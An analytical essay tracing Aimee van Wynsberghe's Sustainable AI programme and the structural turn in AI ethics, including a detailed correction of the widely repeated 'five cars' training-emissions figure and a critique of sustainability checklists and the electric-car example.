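# Aimee van Wynsberghe on a structural turn and third wave of AI ethics

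## The call for a third wave of AI ethics, 2020–2021

Aimee van Wynsberghe is a Canadian philosopher of technology at the University of Bonn. Her field, AI ethics, studies the moral and social problems that arise from building and using artificial intelligence. Writers often divide the field's short history into waves, each with its own subject matter and reasons for breaking with the one before, though earlier work may continue alongside it. In early 2021 van Wynsberghe called for a third wave that would address the environmental harm caused by AI, and she named this research Sustainable AI. Three years later she and the philosopher Larissa Bolte redefined the third wave as a structural turn, away from correcting AI systems one at a time and towards the institutions and infrastructure around them.

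### From care robots to Sustainable AI

Van Wynsberghe began in cell biology. As an undergraduate at Western University in Canada, she took a research job at a surgical robotics centre, where she helped test a robot for remote surgery. According to Western News, she started asking how doctors and nurses would deal with patients they had never met, and the centre's medical director had no answer but suggested she study ethics. In 2012 she defended a doctoral dissertation at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, on the ethical design of care robots, machines that assist nurses.

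Her method from those years is called care-centred value-sensitive design. Value-sensitive design is an older approach to computer systems in which designers identify the moral and social values a product will affect and account for them throughout the design process. Critics objected that it offered no grounds for choosing some values over others. In a 2016 paper, van Wynsberghe explained her answer, which was to take the values from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities. The political theorist Joan Tronto had divided caring into four stages, each with a moral quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking it on (responsibility), doing the physical work (competence), and finding out from the person cared for whether the work met the need (reciprocity). These four qualities became the values to design for. An ethicist and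 a roboticist collect data on a care practice, analyse the values in it, compare scenarios and recommend changes to the robot. They can shape the whole interface and the robot's degree of autonomy if they start early, but can make only small adjustments to hardware or software if they start late.

The object of study was therefore one robot in one practice, and ethics entered through the people designing it. Van Wynsberghe counted users, regulators and policymakers among those whose ethics mattered, but the method includes no step for them. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a 2024 study of robot design, says that the work was widely acclaimed but that no empirical study was known to have followed the method through.

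In June 2018 the European Commission appointed van Wynsberghe to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member body from universities, civil society and industry that advised on AI policy and ethics, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). She served as a rapporteur until 2020, according to *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a profile by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In November 2020 the University of Bonn (2020) announced that she had won a Humboldt Professorship, a German prize worth €3.5 million that brings researchers from abroad, and that she wanted to make Bonn the world centre for Sustainable AI. She moved there in early 2021 and that November founded the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, which studies harms such as carbon emissions, mining and electronic waste.

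### Two third waves

Carly Kind announced a third wave of AI ethics before van Wynsberghe did. Kind, a human rights lawyer, directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London. In August 2020 she set out her own three waves in an article for the technology news site VentureBeat (2020).

Philosophers led Kind's first wave, which focused on principles. Between 2016 and 2019 various bodies published 74 sets of them, and in her view they were rarely specific enough to settle a real case. They also assumed that AI would help with whatever problem was at hand, and critics suspected the big technology companies of encouraging ethics to delay legislation. Computer scientists led the second wave and tried to build fairness into models as a mathematical constraint. They had good reason to, since researchers had shown that facial recognition software from Microsoft and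 IBM made more errors on women and people of colour, and journalists at ProPublica had found that a sentencing tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Kind objected that a technical fix lets people ask whether a system works without asking whether anyone should use it. Her third wave addressed power, equity and justice. Its landmarks were a Dutch court shutting down a fraud-detection algorithm and British school students protesting in the streets against exam results decided by an algorithm.

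| Wave | Kind, August 2020 | Van Wynsberghe, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ethical principles, mostly from philosophers | Superintelligence and robot uprisings |
| Second | Technical fixes for bias, from computer scientists | Practical problems of machine learning: opaque algorithms, biased data, facial and emotion recognition |
| Third | Power, equity and justice | The environmental impact of AI |

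The two schemes share little beyond the numbering. Kind sorts the field mainly by who is doing the work and with what tools, while van Wynsberghe sorts it by topic. Van Wynsberghe places facial recognition in the second wave, but Kind counts as third-wave achievements a British court's ruling against police use of the technology and the decisions by Amazon and IBM to suspend sales. Van Wynsberghe's list omits the principles that make up Kind's first wave. Neither author counts publications or offers any other measure of when one wave gave way to the next, so both schemes work better as arguments about where the field should go than as histories of it.

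Kind's third wave was already structural. She described it as "preoccupied with structural issues" and insisted that AI systems are sociotechnical systems, which nobody can understand apart from the society that uses them. Her examples included anti-competitive conduct by large companies, the working conditions of platform labour, the weak bargaining position of public bodies that buy algorithms, and the climate impact of training AI models. Van Wynsberghe's third wave of 2021 was therefore one item on Kind's list, and the structural turn of 2024 is closer to Kind's 2020 description than to van Wynsberghe's 2021 version. The 2021 paper does not discuss Kind's scheme, but it gave a definition and a set of policies for a subject that Kind had covered in half a sentence.

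### The 2021 paper

Van Wynsberghe divided Sustainable AI into two branches. AI for sustainability means using AI to reach environmental or development goals, such as bringing affordable clean energy to more people. The sustainability of AI concerns the impact of making and running AI systems. In 2021 she discussed this mostly as carbon emissions from training, the computation that fits a model to its data before it is put to use. She thought the first branch was well established and the second was short of research and funding. Her main claim is that nobody can achieve the first without dealing with the second. For example, a model that helps a city save energy also produces emissions, so its net effect is unknown until someone counts them.

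Van Wynsberghe first defines Sustainable AI as a field of research covering the whole life cycle of AI, from design through training to use. By the paper's conclusion, she defines it as a movement to change that life cycle toward ecological integrity and social justice, and she widens its subject to the entire sociotechnical system. The second definition commits her to much more, because members of a movement have already agreed on a direction, while a researcher in the field could still find that a given system's footprint hardly matters.

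Van Wynsberghe deliberately took the word "sustainable", along with its difficulties, from the literature on sustainable development, meaning development that meets present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. She named three tensions: between innovation in AI and a fair distribution of resources, between justice among people alive now and justice towards later generations, and among the needs of sustainability's three pillars, the environment, society and the economy. An example of the second is a model that helps a utility extend its grid, which serves people today while some of the harm from its emissions falls on people not yet born. She gave no method for settling such conflicts. She also said she would not discuss each pillar in turn, and only the environmental one gets sustained treatment.

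Van Wynsberghe's argument depended on rejecting technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. She argued that developers, industry leaders, consumers, citizens and policymakers all choose whether to use AI for a given purpose. To show what is at stake, she contrasted the training of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, with the roughly 600 million people who lack modern electricity. (For a later program, AlphaGo Zero, she cited an estimate of 96 tonnes of carbon dioxide from 40 days of training.) The comparison has moral force but little practical bearing, since cancelling a training run would not supply those people with electricity. Her list also leaves out the unequal power of consumers and the heads of cloud companies to make these choices, the kind of issue Kind had wanted the third wave to discuss.

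From the claim about choice van Wynsberghe drew a set of proposals:

- Governments should treat AI as an experiment on society, with safeguards to match, and set up Sustainable AI taskforces that consult experts on its environmental impact.
- Companies and public institutions should have to report the carbon emissions of all their training and tuning, and public money should go to smaller firms working on sustainable AI.
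- Institutions such as the European Commission should create a proportionality framework, to judge whether the task a model will perform justifies the footprint of training it.
- Technology companies should have to use software such as Carbontracker, which predicts the emissions of a training run while it is under way and allows the user to stop it. Van Wynsberghe wanted policymakers to use such tools to enforce a limit.

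Reporting was the least controversial of these ideas, but it is still rare. In May 2026, less than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, had any disclosed environmental footprint, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026).

The proportionality test is bolder and much harder to apply, because somebody has to rank the purposes AI is used for. Van Wynsberghe told Western News that policymakers might allow a carbon-intensive algorithm for working out how proteins fold but forbid it for writing poetry. In the paper she wanted to rule out tuning large language models for recruitment, a use she called menial as well as ethically troubling. She offered no scale for ranking the cases in between. The test also assumes that a model has one task, known in advance. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up new tasks from a few examples without retraining, which Patterson,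 Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, count as a possible energy saving. A single training run can therefore produce a model used for both poetry and biology. Patterson and colleagues add that most companies use more energy running their models than training them, so a check at the training stage misses most of the energy use.

The remedies are also narrower than the definition. Van Wynsberghe said that Sustainable AI addresses the whole sociotechnical system, but the carbon report, the proportionality test and the cut-off switch each apply to one model at a time. In that respect, the 2021 proposals still resemble her work on care robots.

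### The five-car figure

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a University of Massachusetts Amherst study of language-processing models, supplied the figure van Wynsberghe relied on most in 2021. Training a single model can emit about 600,000 lb of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. She opened her paper with this figure and told Western News that this much was emitted "just to train an AI system".

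The 626,155 lb figure is Strubell and colleagues' estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one, not for training a single model. Their table shows that training the model in question, a translation system called Transformer (big), emits 192 lb of carbon dioxide equivalent. Engineers run such a search once and can then reuse the result many times. Van Wynsberghe included the words "with neural architecture search" when she repeated the figure later in her paper, but the opening omits them, and her argument treats the figure as the emissions from training an ordinary model.

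The estimate for the search was itself far too high. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a correction in April 2021, after van Wynsberghe had written her paper. Their group included everyone who had run the search, so they knew what it had involved. Strubell and colleagues had worked from this formula:

emissions = chips × training steps × hours per step × emissions per chip-hour

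With 8 chips, 979 million steps, 0.00028 hours per step and about 0.2855 lb per chip-hour, the result is 626,155 lb, or 284 tonnes. But the Google team had saved money by searching with a smaller model and an eighth of the data per step. Using 1 chip and 0.00012 hours per step brings the total down to 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues then adjusted for the chips and data centre Google had actually used and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the original estimate.

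The drop from 284 to 15.2 tonnes corrects a mistake, and an outsider can check it against the published description of the search. The further drop to 3.2 tonnes relies on Google's own measurements and reflects a slightly different quantity, since Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate the emissions of running the search on standard chips in an average American data centre. Patterson and colleagues were gracious about the error, conceding that the original paper had scattered the necessary details over several subsections. They concluded that developers should publish their own energy use so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Van Wynsberghe also wanted developers to report their energy use, but she wanted to make reporting compulsory.

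Many others have misread the figure in the same way. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, point to papers that mistook the emissions from the search for those from training the model it found. Training that model emitted 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the figure for the search. The 2.4 kg takes into account Google's purchases of clean energy; without them, the 2021 paper gives 14.3 kg. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell co-wrote, trace the confusion to a widely shared tweet of the table. Of the 100 news articles they examined on ChatGPT's energy use, 9 repeated the five-car claim for training language models.

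Van Wynsberghe drew a second finding from the 2019 study, that tuning a model takes more resources than training it initially. She described tuning as re-purposing or refining a model, and worried that models in use would need it constantly as social habits change. Strubell and colleagues meant a more laborious process of searching for good hyperparameters (the settings that engineers fix before training starts). They examined about six months of logs from such searches for one of their own models, covering 4,789 training jobs, and estimated that tuning the model for a new dataset takes 24 jobs. Each job used 120 hours of processor time, so a single "tune" used 2,880. Van Wynsberghe's reading has some basis, because Strubell and colleagues also mention transferring an existing model to a new task. However, their estimate does not cover fine-tuning, where engineers start from a model that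 has already learned most of what it needs, and Patterson and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to save energy. Van Wynsberghe relied on the finding to argue, on environmental grounds, against using tuned language models in recruitment. The 2019 numbers do not support that argument, because the electricity for all 24 jobs cost about $118.

The environmental argument was weak for the models that Strubell and colleagues measured. The 192 lb for Transformer (big) is about a tenth of their figure for one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco, and a proportionality test would be unlikely to forbid it. The general worry was still sound. In the same paper that corrected the estimate for the search, Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. By 2020, a single training run could therefore emit more than five cars.

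These figures are now out of date. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family of models, which Luccioni and colleagues calculate is more than 40 times the five-car figure. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives an estimate of 72,816 tonnes, while the research group Epoch AI estimates 150,000. Epoch AI relied on details of the previous Grok model and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up its training, so outsiders are still estimating emissions after the fact, much as Strubell and colleagues did in 2019.

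## Sustainability as a property of whole systems, 2022–2023

In April 2022 van Wynsberghe co-wrote *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability* (Bolte et al., 2022) with Larissa Bolte, her doctoral student in Bonn, and Tijs Vandemeulebroucke, a postdoctoral researcher in her lab. They judged it too narrow to assess AI one model at a time, as van Wynsberghe had in her 2021 remedies. They treated sustainability as a property of whole systems, such as economies and ecosystems, and concluded that it makes little sense to call an AI model sustainable by itself.

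### The SustAIn report

The three developed their argument by criticising a German report, to their knowledge the first policy document on AI ethics centred on sustainability. The report came from SustAIn, a project run by an institute for ecological economics, the Technical University of Berlin and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and funded by the German environment ministry. In *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Sustainability criteria for artificial intelligence"), Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2021) call AI sustainable if its development and use respect planetary boundaries, do not reinforce problematic economic dynamics and do not endanger social cohesion. Planetary boundaries are limits on pressures such as climate change and freshwater use, beyond which the damage to ecosystems may be irreversible. Rohde and colleagues intended the definition as a minimum standard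 for every AI system, whatever its purpose, and drew up 13 accompanying criteria.

| Pillar | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Social | Transparency and responsibility; non-discrimination and fairness; technical reliability and human oversight; autonomy and data protection; inclusive and participatory design; cultural sensitivity |
| Economic | Market diversity and use of innovative potential; distribution effects in target markets; working conditions and jobs |
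| Ecological | Energy consumption; greenhouse gas emissions; potential for sustainability in the application; indirect resource consumption |

Each criterion has indicators. One indicator for indirect resource consumption is the share of discarded hardware that is recycled. Five further requirements, such as a code of conduct and a risk management system, apply to the whole organisation.

### Checklists and carefulness

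Bolte and colleagues call this approach checklist ethics. A checklist splits a decision into separate requirements and offers no way to weigh them when they conflict. In an example from Rohde and colleagues themselves, collecting little data protects privacy and saves resources, but a diverse data set requires more data. A developer using the list still does not know which goal to prioritize, whether a good result on one criterion makes up for a bad result on another, or how many criteria a system must meet to count as sustainable.

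Drawing on the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, Bolte and colleagues argue that similar lists work better in medicine because doctors share a goal, the patient's well-being, and have a long record of past decisions to help them interpret vague principles. AI developers lack both. Sustainability might have supplied the shared goal, but Bolte and colleagues find the SustAIn definition too unclear for that. It puts the economy in the service of the social and ecological pillars, but the relation between those two is ambiguous. The definition describes ecological sustainability as keeping the planet safe for human beings, which makes it a part of social sustainability, while elsewhere Rohde and colleagues write of just conduct towards nature, as if nature had claims of its own.

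If only human interests count, the word "sustainable" adds little to existing guidelines. The European Commission's expert group on AI had already asked developers to consider future generations and even other living beings, under the headings of fairness and preventing harm. Bolte and colleagues also use the group's guidelines as their standard example of a checklist, because the group derived principles from European values and then turned those principles into an assessment list. Van Wynsberghe had been a member of the group, so she was criticising work she had taken part in. Bolte and colleagues add that researchers in value-sensitive design, the tradition behind her work on care robots, have struggled with the same questions for decades.

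Bolte and colleagues call the second fault an ethics of carefulness, which accepts a technology as given and only tries to limit its harm. They see it in the SustAIn definition, which lists things AI must not do but gives no positive idea of what it should be for, and in the decision to assess particular AI systems. Farming and making clothes become much more of a problem on a massive scale, and Bolte and colleagues expect the same of AI. A developer can meet every criterion for one system without anyone asking whether the world needs another. Bolte and colleagues trace both faults to the isolationist view, which van Wynsberghe and Bolte later treated as the defining feature of AI ethics' second wave.

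The charge about checklists is the stronger of the two, since Rohde and colleagues concede that their indicators capture the interactions between pillars poorly. The charge of carefulness is only partly fair. They reject the idea of technology as a neutral tool and describe AI as something society shapes and can reshape. They distinguish three levels (the AI system, its application and society as a whole), suggest that companies check whether a planned use makes sense at all, and leave some problems, such as climate-neutral data centres, to governments. Most of the indicators apply to a single system or organisation, but Rohde and colleagues chose that level deliberately, because guidelines that assign no responsibility are ineffective.

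Bolte and colleagues grant that criteria for a single system have the advantage of making it clear who should act. A developer can cut the energy use of a model, whereas nobody is responsible for the energy use of an economy full of AI. The advantage is smaller in practice, since the SustAIn team's first conversations with companies suggested that companies can rarely say how much energy a single AI system uses.

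The SustAIn team then expanded the list in *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), which set out 19 criteria with 67 indicators and added the natural environment as a fourth level. AlgorithmWatch (2023) published a questionnaire based on the criteria, with traffic-light colours to help companies rate their own answers. Project-level work has continued since, as in *Impact Matters!* (2026), an audit method for AI projects that cites the 2023 framework.

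### The energy-efficient house

As an alternative, Bolte and colleagues propose an ethics of desirability, which starts by asking what kind of technology people want and who gets to decide. They base it on the work of the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg, who holds that a technology reflects the demands of the people who had the power to shape it. Even "efficient" has no meaning until someone has chosen a purpose. Groups with less power tend to be heard only after the design is fixed, so meeting their demands takes expensive additions, and ethics then looks like an obstacle to progress.

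Feenberg's example of a better way is an energy-efficient house. A builder could provide shelter, warmth and light separately, adding a heating system for one and lamps for another. In the energy-efficient house, the single decision to face the building towards the sun serves all three. The demand for energy efficiency came early enough to shape the whole design. Bolte and colleagues point out that if buyers had wanted the cheapest possible house, builders would have found a different unifying feature.

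AI developers face many conflicting demands. For example, their systems should be accurate, which takes huge amounts of data, but also use as little energy as possible. Bolte and colleagues think that choosing a goal at the outset could change how AI develops, and that people who live with the effects of its mining and waste should help choose that goal. They don't describe any AI system designed this way.

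The house is a persuasive example because people agree on what energy efficiency is and can measure it. Bolte and colleagues accept that sustainability would have to be just as well defined before it could guide AI. Even then, having a single goal would not eliminate trade-offs. If a house that faces the sun costs more, someone has to decide whether efficiency matters more than the cost. People living near a cobalt mine may disagree about whether they want it closed or want better wages from it. An ethics of desirability includes more people in that disagreement but, like the checklist, provides no rule for resolving it.

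### What can be sustainable

Bolte and colleagues define a complex system as one made up of many elements (organisms, technologies) and actors (people, companies, political institutions) that interact, exchange information with each other and their surroundings, and adapt their internal structure in response. They define sustainability as a measure that maintains the organisation and structure of such a system, which could develop along several paths.

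They argue that if an AI model is only an object, it is not the kind of thing that can be sustainable. If it is a complex system, calling it sustainable means that it can maintain its own structure, which is no reason to want it. In both cases, the useful question is whether the model helps or harms larger systems that are worth keeping.

This follows from the definition, which readers need not accept. People who call a fishing method sustainable mean that it leaves enough fish in the sea, not that the method preserves itself. Rohde and colleagues use the word in this ordinary way when they call AI sustainable if it respects planetary boundaries, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Van Wynsberghe herself did not keep to the stricter usage. In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2022), published in the same journal issue ten days after the first paper, Robbins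 and van Wynsberghe write that particular AI systems may be environmentally sustainable in particular contexts and give green servers as an example.

Planetary boundaries limit the total pressure on the Earth, and no single training run can cross one. To say whether a model respects them, someone first has to decide how large a share of the total it may use. That share can't be determined from the model alone, because it depends on what else people want to use it for. One attempt to work with such shares is a proposal in the same special issue to give software developers "sustainability budgets". The issue's editors, van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, summarise it in *Towards the Sustainability of AI* (2023).

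The definition's most serious weakness is that it is purely descriptive. A coal industry or a corrupt government can also maintain its structure. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed over which systems to preserve. Supporters of weak sustainability want to keep the economy growing and accept the loss of natural resources as long as human-made ones compensate for it. Supporters of strong sustainability hold that nothing can replace certain parts of nature. Both positions fit the definition equally well, though they would lead to opposite decisions about a forest in the way of a data centre.

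Bolte and colleagues admit this and leave the normative framework for later. They say researchers would have to model the relevant social, economic and ecological systems, judge which of them deserve protection, and develop a theory for making such judgements. They add that these tasks depend on each other, since researchers need to know what matters before they can decide what to model. In the same special issue, the philosopher Aurélie Halsband offers one candidate framework, arguing that justice between generations is the core of sustainability. This would give the definition a purpose, but it would not settle the conflict between people alive now and people not yet born, which van Wynsberghe raised in 2021 and left open.

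### AI as infrastructure

Robbins and van Wynsberghe argue that although every industry uses energy, AI deserves special attention because it is becoming infrastructure that other services depend on. They draw on four of the nine properties of infrastructure listed by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. Infrastructure is embedded in other technologies, as machine learning is in Google Maps. People use it without noticing it, as when Netflix viewers see recommendations but not the algorithm behind them. They notice it when it fails, as when Google's image software labelled people of colour as gorillas. It also builds on older infrastructure, as the early internet did on telephone lines.

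An ordinary database has all four of these properties, so they are not specific to AI. Robbins and van Wynsberghe's best example of dependence is the Facebook outage of 2021, when many businesses in Ghana could not function. The outage shows that those businesses relied on Facebook, but not that they relied on its machine learning.

Robbins and van Wynsberghe describe AI as infrastructure because of the risk of lock-in. The standard case is a coal power plant, which is expensive to build and cheap to run. Once it exists, its owners, customers and local politicians have reasons to keep it going, even after better options appear. Robbins and van Wynsberghe fear that schools, hospitals and governments will come to depend on AI in the same way before anyone knows how it affects the environment. They list five sources of environmental impact to assess first: making the hardware, collecting and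 transmitting data, training and running models, disposing of the hardware, and meeting ethical requirements. For example, making AI more transparent can increase its footprint, because some methods for explaining a model's decisions need a trained model of their own.

The list is more useful than the numbers that go with it. Robbins and van Wynsberghe repeat the five-car figure as the emissions of "common large AI models" a year after Google's researchers corrected it, though they add that fine-tuning may emit far less. They also do not estimate what it would cost a hospital or a government to give up AI later, which determines whether lock-in exists.

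The comparison with coal is also limited, because a data centre can switch to cleaner electricity without replacing its computers, whereas a coal plant has to burn coal. Robbins and van Wynsberghe call this reply frivolous because all energy use matters in a climate emergency. Their objection is reasonable where clean electricity is scarce, since a data centre then takes power that others could have used. But they also say that models and hardware need frequent replacement, and each replacement is a chance to choose differently. If AI does cause lock-in, the power stations built to supply it and the habits of the organisations that use it are more likely to be the source than the chips.

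In AlgorithmWatch's *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), an interview in the SustAIn project's magazine, van Wynsberghe repeated her call for governments to make carbon reporting compulsory. She also wanted them to require large technology companies to investigate the conditions in which workers mine their minerals. She thought the draft EU AI Act did nothing for sustainability because it did not require companies to assess ecological harm as a risk. Once data existed, she said, lawmakers could discuss a cap on the number of processors and hours used to train an algorithm. Her demand about minerals concerned the supply chain, but the cap would still apply to single models.

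### Stricter uses of the label

Two further papers from 2023 were attempts to curb loose use of the word "sustainable". In one, Falk and van Wynsberghe examined AI for sustainability, the first of the two branches of Sustainable AI. They searched two databases of academic literature and found 8,756 publications, with annual output rising to almost 2,000 in 2022. They had planned to sort these into the two branches but gave up because authors used "sustainability" too loosely for the publications to be classified.

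Falk and van Wynsberghe instead proposed that an application counts as AI for sustainability only if it gathers information, takes part in an action that serves an environmental goal, and comes with an analysis of its own environmental impact. A sprayer that identifies weeds by camera meets the first two conditions. In Brazil, such a system saved 61% of the spray on average. A program that forecasts coastal floods meets only the first, and they would call it "AI towards sustainability". They point to the German floods of July 2021, which killed 184 people in two states. The authorities knew of the danger, yet about a third of respondents to a later survey had received no warning, and 85% of those who had been warned did not expect severe flooding.

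The flood is a good argument against trusting in information alone, but it does not support the distinction Falk and van Wynsberghe draw. The warning system failed in 2021, and with better warnings the same forecast would have saved lives. Whether a prediction leads to action depends on institutions, as one would expect from the 2022 paper, so it cannot be judged by testing what the software does. The third condition is also weaker than it looks. Falk and van Wynsberghe want developers to report and reduce their emissions, but they think nobody can yet calculate whether an application does more good than harm overall, so a system could earn the label and still do net damage. For now they decline to give the label to any system, since so few come with an analysis of their own harms.

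Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel propose a stricter test. They ask four questions about an AI system: whether its purpose is good for the environment and for society, and whether the way people build and run it is good for each. A system has "thick" sustainability if it passes on every question that applies, and "thin" sustainability if it passes on only some. In their view, thin sustainability does not justify calling a system sustainable. They apply the test to a Google language model and find that it fails. Training it used a great deal of energy, and it had no clear environmental purpose. Filtering its training data for offensive language may have made it safer to talk to, but also removed the language of some minority groups.

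Bolte and colleagues had asked, among other questions about checklists, how many criteria a system has to meet. Here it has to meet all of them. The drawback is that the label cannot distinguish a system with one defect from a system with four. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel consider the objection that partial improvements deserve some credit, and reply that a generous label would mainly help companies that want to look green. They accept that perhaps no AI system currently qualifies.

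They also doubt that any could qualify in an economy that depends on growth. When AI makes a process more efficient, the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it. This rebound effect can cancel the saving. Companies that build greener AI will also build more of it. Efficiency then only delays when the economy crosses the planetary boundaries, and sustainable AI becomes "self-defeating". *Rethinking Sustainable AI* argues more harshly that enthusiasm for sustainable AI co-opts genuine climate solutions and creates an illusion of progress.

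The argument from growth assumes that an economy cannot grow without using more resources. Rohde and colleagues describe the opposite assumption as disputed, and Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel give no figures for AI that would settle the question. If they are right, their conclusion applies to bicycles and solar panels as much as to language models, because a growing economy will make more of all three. The argument would then support changing the economy, but would give no particular reason to be wary of AI.

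## The structural turn in AI ethics, 2024

By 2023 van Wynsberghe had named and defined Sustainable AI and described many of the harms it covers, but she had not shown that it deserved to be called a wave. It could have been ordinary AI ethics applied to a new subject. Bolte and van Wynsberghe (2025) raise this doubt themselves in *Sustainable AI and the third wave of AI ethics*, which went online in July 2024 and appeared in a journal issue in April 2025. They conclude that the third wave is a change in where ethicists look for problems and remedies, and that the environment is only one of its subjects.

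Bolte and van Wynsberghe ask whether Sustainable AI changes AI ethics as deeply as the "Terrestrial Turn" was meant to change the philosophy of technology. The philosophers Pieter Lemmens, Vincent Blok and Jochem Zwier called for that turn in 2017. They thought that philosophers should study technology as a planetary phenomenon and rethink innovation and progress accordingly, rather than just add an environmental angle to existing theories.

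### What makes a wave

Bolte and van Wynsberghe start with another way of dividing the field, which Ryan and colleagues proposed in 2021. Short-term problems are those engineers can expect to fix in current AI systems. Medium-term problems arise once AI becomes part of larger sociotechnical systems. Long-term problems, such as superintelligence, touch on the nature of society or humanity. Bolte and van Wynsberghe object that short-term risks can have long-term effects, and that people may be able to act on a long-term risk today. For example, a training run may last only weeks, but its carbon dioxide will warm the planet for centuries.

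This is a good reason to drop the labels, but not the categories. Ryan and colleagues define the categories mainly by where a problem arises, and their medium-term category is already close to what Bolte and van Wynsberghe call structural.

Bolte and van Wynsberghe propose distinguishing waves of AI ethics by two criteria rather than by time. The ethical issues under discussion must change, and the new wave must depart from the earlier one on principle. The departure matters more, since a new topic alone would only lengthen the list of issues. On their account, the second wave began when ethicists saw companies and governments using real AI systems and came to find talk of superintelligence irrelevant, insufficient or distracting. The third wave rejects the second wave's isolationist view, in which a model is a separate object for technical experts to correct.

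Bolte and van Wynsberghe add that a departure need not be deliberate, that the new wave need not engage with the old one, and that the old one may continue. These concessions make the history more believable but also very hard to refute, because they leave hardly any pattern of publications that would count against it.

### The electric car

Bolte and van Wynsberghe use "structural" in a deliberately loose sense, to mean that ethicists should analyse the structures around an object, not just the object itself. They adopt the 2022 definition of sustainability as a property of whole systems, but soften it slightly by allowing that an object can be sustainable relative to the system it belongs to.

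Their main example is the electric car. They say that a car charged with electricity from coal or oil may cause at least as much greenhouse gas as a conventional car. Its battery needs "rare earth minerals, lithium in particular", which often come from the Global South, where mining exploits workers and poisons land and water. The car is therefore only as sustainable as its whole supply chain.

The claim about emissions is out of date. Negri and Bieker (2025), in *Life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions from passenger cars in the European Union*, counted emissions from making the car and its battery, producing the fuel or electricity, driving, maintenance and recycling. An electric car on the average European grid emits 63 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilometre over its lifetime, compared with 235 for a petrol car. Making an electric car causes about 40% more emissions than making a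 petrol car, mostly because of the battery, but lower emissions from use offset the difference within about 17,000 km. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* finds that electric cars also have lower lifetime emissions in all the other countries it compares, including those that burn a lot of coal.

| Where the car runs | Lifetime emissions of an electric car compared with a petrol car | Source |
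|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 23% lower | IEA |
| India | 41% lower | IEA |
| China | 44% lower | IEA |
| United Kingdom | 60% lower | IEA |
| United States | 64% lower | IEA |
| European Union | 73% lower | Negri and Bieker |
| European Union, renewable electricity only | 78% lower | Negri and Bieker |

The grid explains only part of this variation. Americans drive long distances, which gives an electric car more chance to offset the emissions from making its battery, and the two sources assume different lifetimes for the car. Assumptions about the future also matter. When Negri and Bieker held the electricity mix at its 2023 level, shortened the car's life to 15 years and used official consumption figures, their estimate for the electric car rose by 64%, but was still only about half the figure for a petrol car. For India, a review of six earlier assessments attributes nearly three-quarters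 of the variation in car emissions to the grid, laboratory test assumptions and real driving conditions, according to ICCT's *BEVs can slash emissions by 38%* (2025).

The claim about minerals also needs correcting, because lithium is not a rare earth. The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths Statistics and Information* limits that group to scandium, yttrium and the lanthanides. Australia is the largest lithium producer, with 92,000 of the roughly 290,000 tonnes mined outside the United States in 2025, according to Jaskula's *Lithium* (2026). China and Chile come next, and most of the rest comes from Africa and South America, so "often the Global South" is fair. Bolte and van Wynsberghe cite no source for their claim that miners often work in slave-like conditions. The environmental harm is better documented. DW's *Are electric cars really bad for the environment?* (2026) links lithium and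 cobalt mining to habitat destruction and reports that producing a tonne of lithium takes about 2 million litres of water. A tonne is enough for about 125 cars, so the lithium for each car takes about 16,000 litres.

With the facts corrected, the example supports a weaker conclusion. The same electric car can cut emissions by a quarter or by three-quarters depending on the grid, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the car. But it emits less than the petrol car on every grid in the table, so someone choosing between the two can learn a lot from the artefact itself. The wider system matters more for questions the comparison leaves out, such as whether a city should build roads or railways, or who bears the burdens of a mine.

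### Efficiency and total energy use

The rebound effect makes a stronger case for looking beyond the artefact. Bolte and van Wynsberghe take it from Lorenz Hilty and colleagues, who described it for computing in 2006. The arithmetic is simple:

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI service performs a million tasks a day at 10 watt-hours each, or 10 megawatt-hours. Its engineers then cut the energy per task to 2 watt-hours. If demand stays the same, the total falls to 2 megawatt-hours. If the lower price attracts 3 million tasks, the total is 6 megawatt-hours, and half of the saving is gone. At 5 million tasks none of the saving is left, and at 8 million the service uses 16 megawatt-hours, more than before. The engineers control only the energy per task, while the number of tasks depends on prices, habits and business plans, which an audit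 of the model would miss.

Growth in demand counts as rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. If the service would have reached 8 million tasks anyway because the model had become more useful, the old design would have used 80 megawatt-hours, so the engineers have saved 64.

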